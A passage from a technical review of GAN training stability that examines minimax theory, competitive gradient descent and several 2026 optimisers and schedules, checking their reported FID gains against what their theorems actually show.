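The combination that scored best is hard to reconcile with the minimax account. A Wasserstein discriminator with no limit on its slope can increase a positive V without bound by scaling up its output. If every generator leaves some mismatch that the discriminator can detect, V has no upper limit for any generator, so the game has no minimax solution and therefore no proximal equilibrium. Training also cannot have an ordinary fixed point with V above zero, because the discriminator's gradient would always favour scaling up its output. Good images from this setup must depend on how the two networks train together, as Schäfer and colleagues argue.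 The image scores do not show whether the weights were settling or still moving.

A method can make training more stable without bringing it closer to a Nash equilibrium or a local minimax point. In V = x² + 10xy + y², the origin is neither, because it is the worst choice for the maximising player. With a learning rate of 0.03 for both players, simultaneous training moves away from the origin, while alternating training converges to it very slowly, multiplying the distance by 0.998 per round. Competitive gradient descent converges faster, multiplying the distance by 0.956. Schäfer and colleagues think this stronger convergence is useful because it keeps good generators in place.

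### Optimisers and schedules from 2026

*Controlled-Minimax* (Luo, Chen and Zhu, 2026) aims to stabilise GAN training by treating the parameters as a physical system with a velocity and adding friction, set by a gain λ that is unrelated to the proximal λ. A second gain, β, feeds each network part of its opponent's motion. The paper compares the method with StyleGAN2-ada, an established image GAN, after seven days of training. The ranges in the table show how much FID varied during the last day.

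| Dataset | Baseline FID | Best FID with the new method | Baseline range | New range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.37 | 2.91 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| LSUN Cat (cat photographs) | 10.48 | 8.18 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| FFHQ (face photographs) | 7.81 | 5.46 | 0.39 | 0.16 |

The new method's score on each dataset is the best from nine settings, which favours the new method. But 25 of the 27 settings beat their baseline, so picking the best does not explain all of the improvement. Comparing the methods after a fixed time also favours faster training, so the baseline might have caught up later.

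Luo and colleagues prove that, with enough friction, the method makes the velocities shrink to zero exponentially fast. The parameters therefore stop moving, but not necessarily where the gradients are zero. In V = xy, for example, a system with friction 3 and no coupling that starts at (1, 0) with the velocity of ordinary gradient training stops at (0.9, 0.3), where neither gradient is zero.

The algorithm Luo and colleagues ran also differs from the system in their proof. The friction term multiplies each network's learning rate by 1 − λ, a reduction of 10% at the largest value they tried on images. The other term adds β times the opponent's gradient. They used a positive β in all their image runs, and in V = xy a positive β pushes the parameters away from the equilibrium. Their plots for the Dirac-GAN show an inward spiral, which this update produces only with a negative β. They acknowledge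 the gap between their smooth equations and discrete steps. Their FID improvements are useful, but the theorem does not explain them.

In *Orthogonal Updates for the Win*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) build on Muon, an optimiser that replaces each matrix of averaged gradients with the nearest orthogonal matrix, so that a step has equal size in every direction. Their method, AdaSGDA, also sets the learning rates automatically. It divides the generator's step by the larger of two running totals of past gradients, one for each network. Large past gradients in the discriminator therefore slow the generator, which is like raising τ during training.

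The convergence theorem for AdaSGDA assumes that V is strongly concave for the maximising player, which holds near the solution of the Gaussian example but not for neural discriminators. In tests on a small WGAN-GP, FID after 70 minutes on CIFAR-10 was 79.2 with Muon, 75.9 with AdaSGDA and 66.9 with a version that also reduces gradient noise. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the scores were 76.5, 71.6 and 66.7.

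These are large gains over Muon, but all the models are poor by current standards, since R3GAN reaches an FID of 1.96 on CIFAR-10. FID was still falling for every method at the last measurement. The experiment shows that the new optimiser makes faster progress early in training, but it does not show whether it settles.

The statistical test that Kim and colleagues use to switch between networks changes the schedule and leaves the optimiser alone. During a discriminator phase, it examines the hypothesis that the real and generated distributions are within a distance a of each other. Each pair of one real sample x and one generated sample y gets the score

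4σ(D(x))σ(−D(y)) / (1 + a)²

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If the hypothesis is true, this score averages at most 1. The method combines the scores by multiplication, and a large enough product is evidence that the discriminator can tell the two distributions apart. Training then switches to the generator, until a second test shows that the discriminator's advantage has fallen below a set level. A cap on the number of discriminator steps prevents that phase from running indefinitely.

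Across artificial mixtures and image datasets, the method matched or beat the best fixed schedules. It aims to keep the discriminator's lead within a useful range, not to bring the weights to rest. The generator exploits a frozen discriminator during each of its phases, so a successful run can consist of repeated small swings in both directions. The method's good scores support the idea that the discriminator must keep up with the generator, but they are not evidence that the pair reaches an equilibrium.

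### Steady scores and steady weights

The scores in most of these experiments come from a few points in training, and a single run's score can change a lot between them. *EmbeddGAN* (2026) tracks FID throughout training for three GANs. On the CelebA faces, the FID of DCGAN, an ordinary convolutional GAN, changed by up to 15 points from one epoch (one pass through the data) to the next. On MNIST, the same model's FID jumped to 25 at epoch 300 and recovered by epoch 325.

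These measurements used 5,000 generated images instead of the usual 50,000, which makes FID less precise, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a 15-point swing. Large swings are therefore good evidence that the live generator has not settled, but steady scores are much weaker evidence that it has. The narrow ranges in the StyleGAN2-ada comparison, for instance, may partly reflect weight averaging.

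A model can also score well without scoring steadily. On CIFAR-10, DCGAN had the best FID of the three models throughout training, although its scores fluctuated the most on faces.
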